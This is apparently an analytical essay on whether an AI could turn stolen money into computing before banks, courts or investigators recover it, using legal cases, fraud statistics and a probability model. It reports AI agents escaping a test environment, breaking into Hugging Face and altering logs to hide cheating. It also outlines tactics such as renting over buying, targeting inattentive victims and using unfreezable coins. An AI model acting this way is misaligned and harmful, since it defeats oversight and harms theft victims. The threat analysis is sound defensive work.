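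After FTX collapsed, politicians who had welcomed Bankman-Fried's donations hurried to get rid of them. Representative Chuy García gave the $2,900 he had received from Bankman-Fried to a Chicago charity. Greg Casar, newly elected in Texas, said he would give about $6,800 to an advocacy group, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). Neither gift went to FTX's customers, but both distanced the politicians from Bankman-Fried. His donations did not protect him. He was soon arrested and is now serving a 25-year sentence.

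Some of his purchases lasted much longer than others. The advertisements had already had whatever effect they would have, and the candidates who won kept their seats. But he lost his access within days, when he would have needed it for years.

### Giving the money back

The larger recipients took years to repay. The main Democratic committees set aside a little over $1 million in December 2022, but more than a dozen groups did not reach agreements to return money until November 2024. The table below lists payments from NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins’ Tainted Contributions*. The first four groups support Democrats and the last two support Republicans.

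| Group | Reported repayment | Date | Known to be unpaid in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Majority PAC | $6 million | November 2024 | None reported |
| Senate Majority PAC | $2 million | December 2024 and December 2025 | $1 million |
| Future Forward | $3.35 million (latest payment) | February 2025 | Not stated |
| Women Vote | $650,000 (latest payment) | April 2026 | $650,000 |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $825,000 | July 2025 | Terms not public |
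| Senate Leadership Fund | $1.05 million | August 2025 | Terms not public |

The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations* describes $14.5 million as recovered by December 2024. That seems to count agreements as well as cash, because it includes the full $3 million from Senate Majority PAC, a third of which was still unpaid in 2026. Adding the later payments by the other groups in the table brings the total paid or promised to about $20.4 million, or 22% of the $93 million, if nothing is counted twice. The true share could be higher, since some settlements are secret and other recipients repaid sums that aren't included here.

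Political committees like Protect Our Future can sometimes repay donations, although Bordeaux told the Associated Press that such donations were "not something they can refund." House Majority PAC, a committee of the same type, repaid two years after the 2022 election. In effect, it had an interest-free loan for the campaign that Bankman-Fried wanted to influence. A committee that has already spent a donation has to repay it with money from later donors. If it has spent everything and has no later donors, it can't repay.

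The repayments did turn the money into a liability for the people who had accepted it. NOTUS reports that they are straining budgets for the 2026 elections, especially for Democrats, who had received far more. That might make campaigns more careful about accepting money from unknown donors. But it does little to deter a donor who wanted something in 2022 and doesn't care who has to repay the money in 2026.

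FTX also had far more time than most thieves, because its customers trusted it for years while their money paid for donations. It filed for bankruptcy three days after the November 2022 elections, when the campaigns had already done most of their spending. A company robbed by wire transfer would usually notice within days or weeks, long before a donor could build that kind of access, but a single gift made just before an election might still have its effect.

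An AI would also have to make political donations through somebody. American campaigns must report their larger donors, and the law forbids giving in another person's name. Bankman-Fried could appear in person as the head of a well-known company, but even then campaigns did not always keep his money. According to The Texas Tribune, he sent $1 million to Beto O'Rourke, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, whose campaign returned it shortly before the scandal broke because it was taken aback by such a large unsolicited gift. The refund went to Bankman-Fried, the man accused of taking the money.

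## Taking back what the money bought

A campaign that still has a donor's money can return it, but if the money has been spent on a machine or diamonds, the victim needs a claim to the item bought. English and American courts allow such claims. The victim proves them by *tracing*, or following the money from the account it left to whatever it bought. A thief who spends the money before any bank reacts can therefore still lose the purchase.

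Whether this would hinder an AI depends partly on what it bought, since some purchases leave nothing to reclaim. It also depends on how long the AI could use the purchase before anyone tried to reclaim it.

### Following money into a purchase

The leading English authority is *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. About 220 people had paid some £2.6 million for plots of land in Portugal, and the money was supposed to stay in a separate account until they received their plots. A man named Murphy, who controlled the companies selling the land, used £20,440 of it to pay two of the five annual premiums on his life insurance. He died in 1991, and the insurer paid out just over £1 million.

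The Court of Appeal would have given the buyers their £20,440 back with interest. The buyers wanted a share of the payout instead, and the Lords agreed. A Melbourne University Law Review note, also titled *Foskett v McKeown*, explains that each side's share depended on how much it had contributed to the premiums. The buyers' money had paid two of the five premiums, so they were due 40%, or about £400,000, nearly 20 times what Murphy had taken. Lord Browne-Wilkinson wrote that the claim rested on ownership and left the court no discretion. He had first sided with the Court of Appeal but changed his mind after reading a colleague's draft.

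The victim can therefore take any gain as well as the original sum. If an AI bought coins with stolen money and they tripled in price, the victim could claim all of them. If it bought a server that lost half its value, the victim could take the server but would have to pursue the thief for the difference.

Thieves often mix stolen money with other money, and English judges have rules for that too. In a 1903 case, a trustee mixed £3,000 of trust money with £4,000 of his own, bought shares for £2,137 and squandered the rest. The court let the trust's beneficiaries claim the shares because it would not accept that the trustee had bought them with his own money and squandered the trust's.

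A 1915 case limited what a victim can trace in an account that has been spent down and refilled. A man collected £455 that he should have passed on to a company, spent all but £25 of it, and later paid in money of his own. When he died the account held £358, but the company could trace only £25, because the rest had never been its money. Suppose an AI puts $1 million of stolen money into an empty account, spends $950,000 on rented computing and then deposits $300,000 earned from freelance work. The account now holds $350,000. Under the 1915 rule, the victim can trace $50,000 of it and has to claim the rest of the loss as an ordinary creditor.

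### What an honest seller may keep

A seller who gives fair value for stolen money without knowing of the theft is a *good-faith purchaser* and may keep the money. Suppose a thief pays such a seller $1 million of stolen money for a machine worth that much. The victim can claim the machine from the thief. If the seller had supplied $1 million of computing time instead, it could still keep the money, but the victim would have nothing to claim.

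The rule goes back at least to *Miller v Race* (1758). A robber took a banknote from the mail, and an innkeeper accepted it the next day in the ordinary course of business. The owner got the Bank of England to stop payment, but the court ruled for the innkeeper. Lord Mansfield held that the owner of stolen money cannot recover it once it has been "paid away fairly and honestly" for something of value. Without this rule, a shopkeeper would have to investigate the history of every banknote.

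More than two centuries later, the House of Lords quoted that passage in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991) while deciding what counts as value. Cass, a partner in a firm of solicitors, took £323,222 from the firm's bank account, and the firm never recovered about £223,000 of it from him. He gambled at the Playboy Club in London and lost £174,745 overall. At most £20,050 of that could have been his own, so at least £154,695 was the firm's. The club had acted innocently and argued that it had given value by letting him play and paying him when he won. The Lords disagreed because an 1845 statute made gambling contracts void, and they ordered the club to repay the £154,695.

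Lord Templeman explained the decision by comparing the club with other people who might have received the money. A car dealer who took £20,000 for a car worth £20,000 would have gained nothing and would owe nothing. A friend who received £20,000 as a gift would have to give it back. But if the friend had innocently spent it on a trip around the world that he would not otherwise have taken, he would owe nothing. If he had bought a car that he would not have bought without the gift, he would owe only its secondhand value.

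He also considered a thief who deposits stolen money in a building society, a kind of savings bank. The victim can recover the deposit unless the building society has innocently paid it out. A cloud company holding a large prepayment for computing it has not yet supplied looks more like the building society than the car dealer. A court might well make it return the unused part, though the judges in this case did not decide that point.

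The table below shows roughly how these principles apply to purchases an AI might make. It assumes that the recipient did not know about the theft and that no bank has already reversed the payment.

| What the AI did with the money | What the recipient may keep | What the victim can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a server at a fair price | The full price | The server |
| Rented computing and used it | The full price | Nothing |
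| Prepaid for computing it has not used | Perhaps nothing | Probably the unused balance |
| Gave the money away | Usually nothing, unless the recipient has spent it in reliance on the gift | Whatever the recipient still has to repay |

The last row helps explain why FTX's lawyers could pursue political committees. The donations were gifts, whereas a television station that sold the committees airtime at its normal price had given value for the money.

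In practice, the good-faith defense protects a seller less when the buyer pays by card, because a chargeback can take back a payment that a court would have let the seller keep. The defense fails if the seller knew the money was stolen, and it may also fail if the seller strongly suspected this and chose not to ask.

Someone who buys the machine from the thief can use the same defense. If an AI's shell company resells a server to an innocent business, that business can normally keep it, and the victim has to trace the money from the resale instead. If the server itself was stolen, however, the thief generally has no ownership to pass on, so even an innocent buyer may have to give it up. An AI that bought hardware with stolen money could therefore resell it more safely than one that stole the hardware.

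### When the money has gone on food and travel

The closest American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Montanile v. Board of Trustees of Nat. Elevator Industry Health Benefit Plan* (2016), which concerned a health plan rather than theft. The plan had paid Montanile's medical bills after he was injured, and it was entitled to repayment from his settlement with the driver responsible, but he spent the money. The Court ruled that if he had spent the whole settlement on untraceable items, the plan could not take his other property instead under the statute it had sued on.

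The law firm Steptoe's *Supreme Court Says Plans Must Move Quickly to Enforce Subrogation Rights* explains that if someone in Montanile's position buys a car, the plan's claim moves to the car, but if he spends everything on food or travel, the claim is gone. Computing time that has been used is like food and travel in this respect, as are wages and advertising.

The case is only a limited guide to theft, because the federal law on benefit plans restricts what the plans can sue for. A theft victim can also sue the thief personally for the full amount. But the victim can collect only from the thief's other property, and an AI may have none that it did not steal.

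The court could order Charles Parks, the Nebraska cryptocurrency miner, to forfeit the Mercedes-Benz he had bought, but it could not take back his trips or return the computing to the cloud providers.

### Claims by the state and by trustees

A victim tracing stolen money alone would struggle to get records from every bank it passed through. Police and prosecutors can demand those records, and a court can order *forfeiture*, in which the state takes the proceeds of a crime or property bought with them. The state may then give the victim the property or its value.

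American prosecutors can seek forfeiture as part of a criminal sentence, or they can bring a civil case against the property itself. A civil case does not require a convicted thief, which would be useful if the thief were an AI. Prosecutors would need to show where the money for a server came from, but not who or what ordered it. A criminal sentence can take more from a human thief, because the court can often seize other property of equal value if he has spent the proceeds. That power would do little against an AI with no lawful property.

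Victims may also recover money through bankruptcy if the thief operated through a company. A trustee takes control of the company's assets and collects what others owe it. In the United States, a trustee can also undo many gifts and bad bargains that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and state laws often cover a longer period. Sellers who gave fair value in good faith are again mostly protected, so a trustee is much more likely to recover a donation than a payment for cloud computing. Victims may have to share what the trustee collects with the company's other creditors.

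A court can appoint a receiver, a person who takes over a business or its property while a case continues. This might be the most disruptive of these remedies for an AI that hid behind a company, because a receiver could take charge of the company's bank accounts and data center contract before any court had decided who owned what.

These procedures can raise substantial sums if the thief bought something that keeps its value. The U.S. Treasury Department seized 822 diamonds from the financier Martin Frankel and auctioned them, intending the proceeds for victims of his schemes. The stones sold for nearly $9 million, according to the jewelry trade magazine JCK.

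### Stanley Rifkin's diamonds

Stanley Rifkin, who stole from Security Pacific National Bank in 1978, also bought diamonds with the money. His case shows that a thief can get past the banks easily and still keep almost nothing. Rifkin was a 32-year-old computer consultant in Los Angeles. One of his clients serviced the bank's computers, so the staff knew him by sight.

He prepared the purchase before he stole the money. According to Time's *The Ultimate Heist*, published that November, he approached a reputable diamond dealer in early October, claiming to represent a legitimate company that wanted millions of dollars' worth of stones. The dealer placed an order with Russalmaz, a firm the Soviet Union had founded to sell its diamonds. Russalmaz then received a message, supposedly from Security Pacific, confirming that the buyer could pay.

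On October 25, Rifkin telephoned the bank under a false name and had it wire $10.2 million to an account in New York. The bank made about 1,500 transfers a day, worth up to $4 billion in total, and this one went through without difficulty. The next day, a man using the dealer's name spent the day at Russalmaz's office in Geneva choosing stones. He came back on October 27 and agreed to pay $8.1 million for 43,200 carats of diamonds. The payment went from New York through a bank in Zurich to Russalmaz, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bank may make $5M profit on theft*.

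The bank didn't notice the theft until the FBI reported it eight days after the transfer, by which time the diamonds were in the United States. Anderson says that banks at the time hoped to spot an unauthorized transfer the next business day, and a senior manager would then call the receiving bank. A call on October 26 might have stopped the money before the buyer had finished choosing the diamonds.

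Rifkin was caught after he tried to sell the diamonds. Five days after the theft, a Beverly Hills jeweler bought twelve of them for $12,000. Rifkin then flew to Rochester, New York, and asked a former business associate to help him sell more, but the associate went to the FBI. Agents arrested Rifkin late on November 5 at a friend's apartment in southern California. He gave them a suitcase containing $12,000 in cash and about 40 packets of diamonds.

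The bank had already recovered about $2 million that Rifkin had not spent. The FBI said Russalmaz had made a legal sale, which put it in the same position as Lord Templeman's car dealer. Officials expected the diamonds to go to the bank and estimated their retail value at $13 million. From that, Time calculated that the bank would make a profit of nearly $5 million.

That calculation was probably too generous. The bank later sold the stones, but a bank selling 43,200 carats of diamonds is unlikely to get retail prices. If the diamonds sold for what Rifkin had paid, the bank would have ended up with about $10.1 million, almost exactly what it lost.

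The conversion time was about two days and the detection lag about eight, so Rifkin had turned the money into diamonds nearly a week before the theft was detected. But the only money he got to spend was $12,000 from the jeweler, about 0.1% of what he stole, and he still had $12,000 in cash when the FBI found him. A thief can do little with diamonds except sell them, and Rifkin was caught before he could sell the rest.

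An AI that bought diamonds would have the same problem, and would also have to find people to carry and sell them. But an AI would be more likely to want something it could use immediately. If Rifkin had instead bought a computer and run it from the day he got it, the bank could have taken the machine after his arrest, but the computer would already have done nine days of work.

### Seizing a machine and stopping it

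The victim mainly cares who owns a server bought with the stolen money. Ownership matters much less to the AI, which needs the server to keep running. Whether the server keeps running and who owns it can be decided at very different times. In the Portland fraud, the FBI seized the money before prosecutors sued for ownership, and settling ownership can take years, as it did for the Massachusetts union.

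Police who find a server can seize it as evidence or have it switched off while its ownership is disputed. A data center operator might not need a court order, because its contract may let it cut off a customer who is breaking the law. The AI loses the use of the machine as soon as the power is cut, even if a court takes another year to return it to the seller. The slow pace of forfeiture is therefore weak evidence that an AI could use stolen money freely in the meantime.

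Investigators have to find the servers before anyone can switch them off. The twenty servers in the earlier $8 million example would need an address, an electricity supply and a network connection, all of which leave records. If the AI spread the servers over twenty small sites, each site would be harder to notice, and investigators would have to find each one separately.

The country where the hardware is kept matters at least as much as the address. The police caught Rifkin with the diamonds because he brought them into the United States to sell. An AI would have no particular reason to bring its hardware home, and could leave the servers in a country whose courts are slow or whose government ignores foreign requests, if it could find somebody there to house them. But most large data centers are in countries where foreign police can expect at least some help.

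Cryptocurrency bought with stolen money can be hard to recover even if a court rules that it belongs to the victim, because no one can move the coins without the secret key that controls them. A judge can jail a person who refuses to hand over the key, but has no comparable way to pressure an AI. If a human helper or an exchange also holds a copy, the court can pressure them instead. Stablecoins are a partial exception, since their issuers can freeze them without the key.

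The later investigators seize the servers, the more computing the AI has already used. Suppose they reach the twenty servers six months after the machines started running. By then the 160 GPUs have supplied about 700,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost roughly $2.5 million to rent at the October 2026 price of $3.53 an hour. The victim still gets the servers, which may have kept most of their value, particularly during a shortage.

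The same figures suggest that an AI expecting seizure would do better to rent, if it could find the machines. $8 million would rent about 520 GPUs for six months, more than three times as many as it bought. The purchased servers would have to run for about 19 months before they supplied more computing than the same money could have rented, even with free electricity and space. A long wait for delivery makes buying less attractive still. Tracing and forfeiture thus limit an AI somewhat even when they come too late to recover the computing, because they make it risky to spend stolen money on equipment that takes so long to pay off.

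Seizing a server can also help investigators stop other machines. They may learn from its disks and logs which programs it ran and which computers it contacted. If the AI has already copied its weights to one of those computers, the seizure won't end the threat, but it may help investigators find the copy sooner. A refund from the seller doesn't provide this information.

### Whom does punishment deter?

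Human thieves have to consider what will happen to them after the money is gone. Rifkin pleaded guilty to two counts of wire fraud and was sentenced in March 1979 to eight years in prison. His lawyer had asked for probation so that Rifkin could teach banks to prevent computer fraud. *Computer thief jailed* (1979), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reports that the judge thought prison would be a "far more effective deterrent than all the lectures he could give."

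Rifkin's first arrest did not deter him. While on bail, he plotted to rob another bank and sought help from a man who turned out to be an undercover FBI agent. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him over that plot, but a woman who had helped him was convicted of conspiracy. One reckless man's case does not show that prison fails to deter thieves in general, because the people it deters do not end up in court.

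The threat of prison probably would not affect an AI at all. A government could threaten to delete an AI that steals, and some AIs might act to avoid that. But an AI that already expects its developers to shut it down when they discover what it has done has little more to lose by stealing. The prospect of eventually losing a machine also does not deter a thief that needs it for only a few weeks. Arresting Rifkin also kept him from stealing again for a while, but taking one server from an AI has that effect only if no other copy of the AI is running.

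The threat of punishment can still deter the people an AI depends on. Rifkin's associate in Rochester had nothing to gain from protecting him and could have been charged if he had sold the stones. The friend who took Rifkin in for the weekend was charged with harboring a criminal. A technician who learns that the servers he looks after were bought with stolen money faces a similar choice, and may well decide that his fee isn't worth the risk of prison. But the threat has no effect on people hired for errands who never learn about the theft.

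## Detection lag set against conversion speed

Nobody freezes an account, asks for a recall or looks for a stolen server until someone notices that money is missing. Under the earlier condition, a purchase succeeds if the conversion time C is shorter than the detection lag D plus the freeze delay F. Earlier sections gave conversion times from an hour for an errand to six months or more for a server. Published figures for how long thefts stay hidden range from hours to a year, largely because they measure different things.

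### Insiders, intruders and false suppliers

Detection takes longest when people steal from their own employers. The survey *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 such cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years. Tampering with checks and payments lasted a median of 13 months, and false expense claims lasted 18.

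These figures measure the time from the first theft to the discovery of the whole scheme, so they overstate the detection lag for most of the money. An employee who steals the same amount every month for a year and is then caught has held each stolen dollar for only about six months on average. On the other hand, the survey can't include frauds that nobody has discovered.

Insiders can hide thefts for so long partly because they control some of the records that would reveal them. In only 11% of the frauds did the thief not try to hide the theft. In 39% the thief created false paper documents, and in 28% false electronic ones. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 for those by ordinary employees.

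An AI agent connected to a company's payment system would be more like an employee than a burglar. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, copies of Sable run inside many companies, where an agent might be able to alter the records a bookkeeper checks. But insiders usually steal slowly. ACFE found a typical loss of $9,400 a month, enough to rent fewer than four H100s at the October 2026 price of $3.53 an hour each. An AI stealing at that rate would need about 270 victims at once to keep 1,000 H100s running.

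Outsiders who break into a computer network are usually found much sooner. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarizes investigations by Mandiant, a Google business that companies call in after a break-in. In 2025 the median intruder spent 14 days in a network before detection, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise to a group of intruders who stay hidden longer, often in network devices that lack standard monitoring.

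This figure measures time from the intruder's entry, which may come long before any money moves, so it can be much longer than the lag between a theft and its detection. Suppose a hacker spends 13 days studying a company's payment system, steals $1 million on the last of them, and is discovered the next day. The intrusion lasted 14 days, but the thief had only one day to spend the money. The time before the theft still matters, because a company that finds the intruder on the tenth day loses nothing.

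There seems to be no equally good figure for how long companies take to notice that an outsider has tricked them into paying. The cases in earlier sections suggest that it takes days to weeks. Rifkin's bank learned of his theft after eight days, and Portland reported its diverted payment the month after someone changed the contractor's bank details. The FBI got banks to freeze 58% of the money in its cases, so many victims very likely noticed while the money was still in an account.

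*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) gives much shorter times. Frauds that use deepfakes (AI-generated voices and video of real people) often take less than 90 minutes, compared with two or three days for older wire fraud. But these times run from the first contact with the victim to the transfer, so they end when the detection lag begins.

In one survey, only 22% of organizations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% in 2023. Jagtiani and colleagues attribute the fall to attacks that move faster than people can respond. That may be right, but one year's change in a survey could have other causes, such as more victims sending money by methods that banks can't reverse.

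### Thefts on a public ledger

Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to time because anyone can see the transfers. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) examines 255 thefts from 2025. The company sells coin-tracing software, so it has an interest in presenting the race between thieves and investigators as close. The thieves first moved the stolen coins about 17 hours after the theft on average, and after two seconds in the fastest case. The first public report came roughly a day and a half after the theft. In about 76% of thefts, the coins moved before the first public report.

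Victims have since become quicker to disclose thefts. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026), also for Global Ledger, examines 224 thefts from the first half of 2026. The average time from theft to public disclosure was 17.7 hours, down from 37.2 a year earlier. The thieves then waited an average of 75.5 hours before first sending coins to an exchange or a mixer (a service that pools many people's coins to hide where they came from), up from 50.8 a year earlier.

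Sypalo and Syrotin's figures only weakly support their suggestion that early publicity is forcing thieves to be more careful. The two intervals add up to 88 hours from theft to first deposit in early 2025 and 93 hours in early 2026. Thieves therefore took about five hours longer, and the wait between announcement and deposit grew mostly because victims announced thefts sooner. Global Ledger puts the average for all of 2025 at 5.2 days, or 125 hours, so thieves may even have been faster in early 2026 than in 2025 as a whole.

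Public disclosure and detection can happen at different times. A company may know about a theft for hours before announcing it, or may first hear of it from a stranger watching the ledger. In the fastest case of 2026, the announcement came 16 minutes after the theft.

The laundering times are only a rough guide to conversion times. In 28% of the 2025 thefts, the last of the coins reached an exchange or mixer within a day, and in half of the thefts they did so within 29 days. Conversion can take longer, because a thief who has sent coins to a mixer hasn't bought anything yet. North Korea's hackers probably needed seven months to cash out the Bybit coins. Conversion can also be faster, since a thief who paid a supplier directly in coins could spend them within minutes.

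### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The incident shows how long a victim and a developer took to respond to AI agents acting without permission, but it provides no evidence about banks because the agents took no money.

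Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents' access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in a test. Staff decide that they don't need to stop it. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system and shuts that system down. |
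| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives a new alert about its own systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containing them. |
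| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. If so, the company noticed the agents almost immediately and spent nearly all of the two days trying to stop them. By contrast, METR's staff took three weeks to notice the thieves using its stolen key, but could then cut them off at once.

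OpenAI took longer, although the agents were running on computers it controlled. It connected them to the break-in 12 days after they reached the internet. Staff received the June alert two weeks before the break-in but let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

A bank can freeze a stolen payment without knowing who took it, just as Hugging Face shut out its attackers before anyone had identified them. Preventing the next theft is harder, because someone has to find the machines running the AI. In the Hugging Face case, finding them took another week, even with the developer investigating its own systems. An AI hidden on rented computers under a false name would probably take longer to find.

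### The odds that a purchase arrives in time

None of these figures gives the distribution of D + F for a theft by an AI, but a simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose the combined delay has a median of *m* days and the same chance of ending on each day that it lasts. The probability that it lasts long enough for a purchase with conversion time *C* to arrive is then

2^(−*C*/*m*).

Each additional *m* days of delivery time halves the thief's chance of success. The table uses three medians. Three days is close to the 68 hours in the earlier bookkeeper example. Three weeks is about how long METR took to notice its stolen key. Six months represents an insider who can falsify the records.

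| Purchase | Conversion time | Median delay of 3 days | Median delay of 21 days | Median delay of 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A courier's errand | 1 hour | 99% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Diamonds, at Rifkin's pace | 2 days | 63% | 94% | 99% |
| Phones or laptops sent through a reshipping helper | 14 days | 4% | 63% | 95% |
| Servers, at the old lead time | 45 days | 0.003% | 23% | 84% |
| Servers, at a 2026 lead time | 180 days | Almost zero | 0.3% | 50% |

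The thief can nearly always get the errand done before the money is taken back, but will almost never receive the server ordered in 2026 unless the theft stays hidden for months. How quickly the victim and the bank act matters most for purchases that take between a few days and a few weeks. With a 14-day delivery, the thief's chance of success rises from 4% to 63% if the median delay is three weeks instead of three days.

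A quick purchase is very hard to stop this way. Victims and banks would have to notice the theft and respond within a median of one hour to reduce the success rate of one-hour purchases to 50%.

The assumption of a constant daily chance of detection fits ACFE's data fairly well, even though people tend to discover thefts at particular times, such as on Monday mornings or when a supplier asks about an unpaid invoice. With a median of 12 months, the model predicts that 29% of frauds would come to light within six months and that 3% would last more than five years. The actual shares were 33% and 5%.

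### Rented computing before the freeze

Rented computing is a metered service, so it doesn't fit in the table. The more useful figure is the average share of the money that the thief gets to use. If the machines start immediately and the money would last *L* days, the average period of use in days is

1.44 × *m* × (1 − 2^(−*L*/*m*)).

The factor of 1.44 converts the median delay into the average, which is higher because a few thefts go unnoticed for a very long time. The table applies the formula to the average theft in the FBI's 2025 cases, about $298,000, and to the earlier $10 million example, again using a rental price of $3.53 an hour.

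| Money and machines | How long the money would last | Average share used, median delay of 3 days | Average share used, median delay of 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $298,000 on 1,000 GPUs | 3.5 days | 68% | 94% |
| $10 million on 1,000 GPUs | 118 days | 4% | 25% |
| $10 million on 20,000 GPUs | 5.9 days | 55% | 91% |

The last row is largely theoretical, given the GPU shortage. If the median delay were three days, a thief with $10 million and 1,000 GPUs would use about $370,000 worth of computing before a freeze, only about $160,000 more than a thief who had stolen $298,000. Stealing 30 times as much money buys less than twice as much computing when the delay is short and machines are limited.

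### Victims who rarely look

The median can also hide large differences between victims. Suppose half of all victims check their accounts every morning and have a median delay of one day, while the other half have a median of 16 days. The median for the whole group is still about three days, but a 14-day delivery succeeds 27% of the time, compared with 4% in the simpler model.

If the thief can tell which victims are slow to notice a theft, its chance of success rises to 55%. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's choice of victims who rarely check their accounts. An AI that had read a company's email before the theft might know when the bookkeeper was on vacation.

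However, a company is likely to notice a missing $8 million sooner than a missing $800, and an order for 20 servers takes longer to fill than an order for a phone. Someone who checks her statement once a month might take a median of three weeks to notice a $1,000 theft, so a phone delivered the next day would arrive before she noticed 97% of the time. The median delay for an $8 million theft might be three days, so servers that take six months would almost never arrive before the theft was noticed. A thief therefore can't count on the longest delay in the first table when making the most valuable purchase.

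In ACFE's figures, frauds that lasted more than five years caused a median loss of $1.1 million, while those caught within six months caused a median loss of only $40,000. Long-running frauds grow large because the thief keeps stealing, so the figures don't show that a single large theft is harder to notice than a small one.

### A thousand small thefts

An AI might try to avoid this problem by taking a little from many people. Florêncio and Herley consider a thief who wants to extract $10,000 in 1,000 transfers of $10. If each transfer has a probability *p* of being noticed, the chance that nobody notices any of them is

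(1 − *p*)^1000.

For the thief to have an even chance of getting through all the transfers unnoticed, *p* must be below 0.07%, which means that account holders notice fewer than one transfer in 1,400. If they noticed even 1%, the thief's chance would be about one in 23,000.

This calculation assumes the scheme ends at the first complaint. That is reasonable if all the money goes to one account, because banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. A thief who spreads the transfers over many accounts loses only some of those accounts after each complaint. But if each account can receive five transfers before a bank freezes it, the thief needs 200 accounts to collect $10,000 and 200,000 to collect $10 million.

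Larger transfers need fewer accounts but are easier to notice. Florêncio and Herley cite Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 money mules and estimated that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a criminal gang. Most mules handled only one transfer. At that rate, an AI would need more than 1,000 mules to move $10 million. These estimates are from around 2010, and an AI might recruit faster than the gangs did, but each mule still has to have a bank account and go to collect the money.

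### If AI speeds up both sides

An AI could probably place orders faster than a human thief, but this would help it very little. If it completed a one-hour purchase in one minute, its chance of success against a median detection lag of three days would rise from 99% to 99.98%. For larger purchases, most of the time goes into manufacturing and shipping, which the buyer can't speed up much by thinking faster.

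Faster detection would change the results much more. If software reduced the median delay from three days to three hours, the thief with 1,000 rented GPUs would use about $15,000 worth of computing on average instead of $370,000. In a 2026 theft from the THORChain cryptocurrency network, monitoring software halted trading within minutes, according to Sypalo and Syrotin, but the thief still got $10.7 million.

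Banks have more trouble acting this quickly because most of their alerts are false. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical regional bank that receives 800 alerts a day, about 90% of them false, and spends 15 minutes on each. That comes to 200 hours of work a day, so an alert about a real theft could wait a long time in the queue. They estimate that an AI assistant could halve the number of alerts people have to review and cut the time for each to nine minutes, which would reduce the work to 60 hours a day. The estimate relies partly on figures from a company that sells such software.

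The main proposal is for banks to use AI to slow down suspicious payments. In the simple model, assuming a median detection lag of three days, a 24-hour hold would reduce the success rate of a purchase that takes one hour from 99% to 79%. The real effect might be larger, because the bank could use the time to call the customer about the payment.

British banks have invested in stopping suspicious payments before the money leaves the customer's account. Jagtiani and colleagues report that the number of cases in which fraudsters tricked customers into sending money fell by 20% in 2024, while the amount lost fell by only 2%, to just over £450 million. The average loss per case rose by about 22%. The banks may have been better at stopping small frauds than large ones, which would be a serious weakness against an AI trying to steal large sums.

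Sellers can also delay delivery. With the same three-day median detection lag, a next-day parcel arrives before the theft is detected 79% of the time, but only 40% of the time if the shop holds the order for three more days. In practice, sellers are likely to delay mainly orders from buyers who already look suspicious.

Better AI could also lengthen the detection lag by making concealment easier. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide their cheating from evaluators. An AI that could produce convincing invoices and bank statements might hide a theft for as long as a dishonest executive can. An automated check would still catch the theft if it compared those documents with records the AI couldn't change, such as the bank's own.

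Criminals have already become much faster at some things without much help from AI. In 2022, when one group broke into a network and handed its access to another, the handover took a median of more than eight hours. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, according to Kutscher, mainly because the first group had begun installing the second group's tools during the break-in. He says the vast majority of breaches in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organizational failures, and he does not consider it the year AI directly caused breaches.

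### Coins that nobody can freeze

All of these calculations assume that somebody eventually stops the money, which often never happens with stolen cryptocurrency. Victims disclosed the thefts of early 2026 within 17.7 hours on average, faster than most companies would discover a false invoice, yet most of the coins were never frozen and only 10.9% of the stolen value was returned.

Even when someone can freeze stolen coins, they may not do it quickly. After a theft from the trading platform Drift Protocol, the stablecoin issuer Circle declined to freeze the coins without an order from a court or the police. After a theft from Kelp DAO, a council that can change the rules of the Arbitrum network used that power to freeze $71 million, about a quarter of what the thief had taken.

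In three cases from early 2026, thieves accepted an offer to keep about 10% of the money as a reward and returned the rest. A person who fears arrest has good reason to take such an offer, but an AI may have much less. North Korea's hackers have little to fear from foreign police, and the four thefts that Sypalo and Syrotin attribute to North Korea accounted for 45% of all the value stolen in that period.

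A thief who holds such coins can wait to spend them. About half of the money stolen in 2025 was still unspent when Global Ledger published its report, which says thieves often wait until investigators are watching less closely. An AI with such coins could order servers with a six-month lead time and pay when they were ready. Its main difficulty would be finding a seller or an exchange that would accept the coins, and a faster response by the victim would help only if it let those businesses recognize the coins as stolen.
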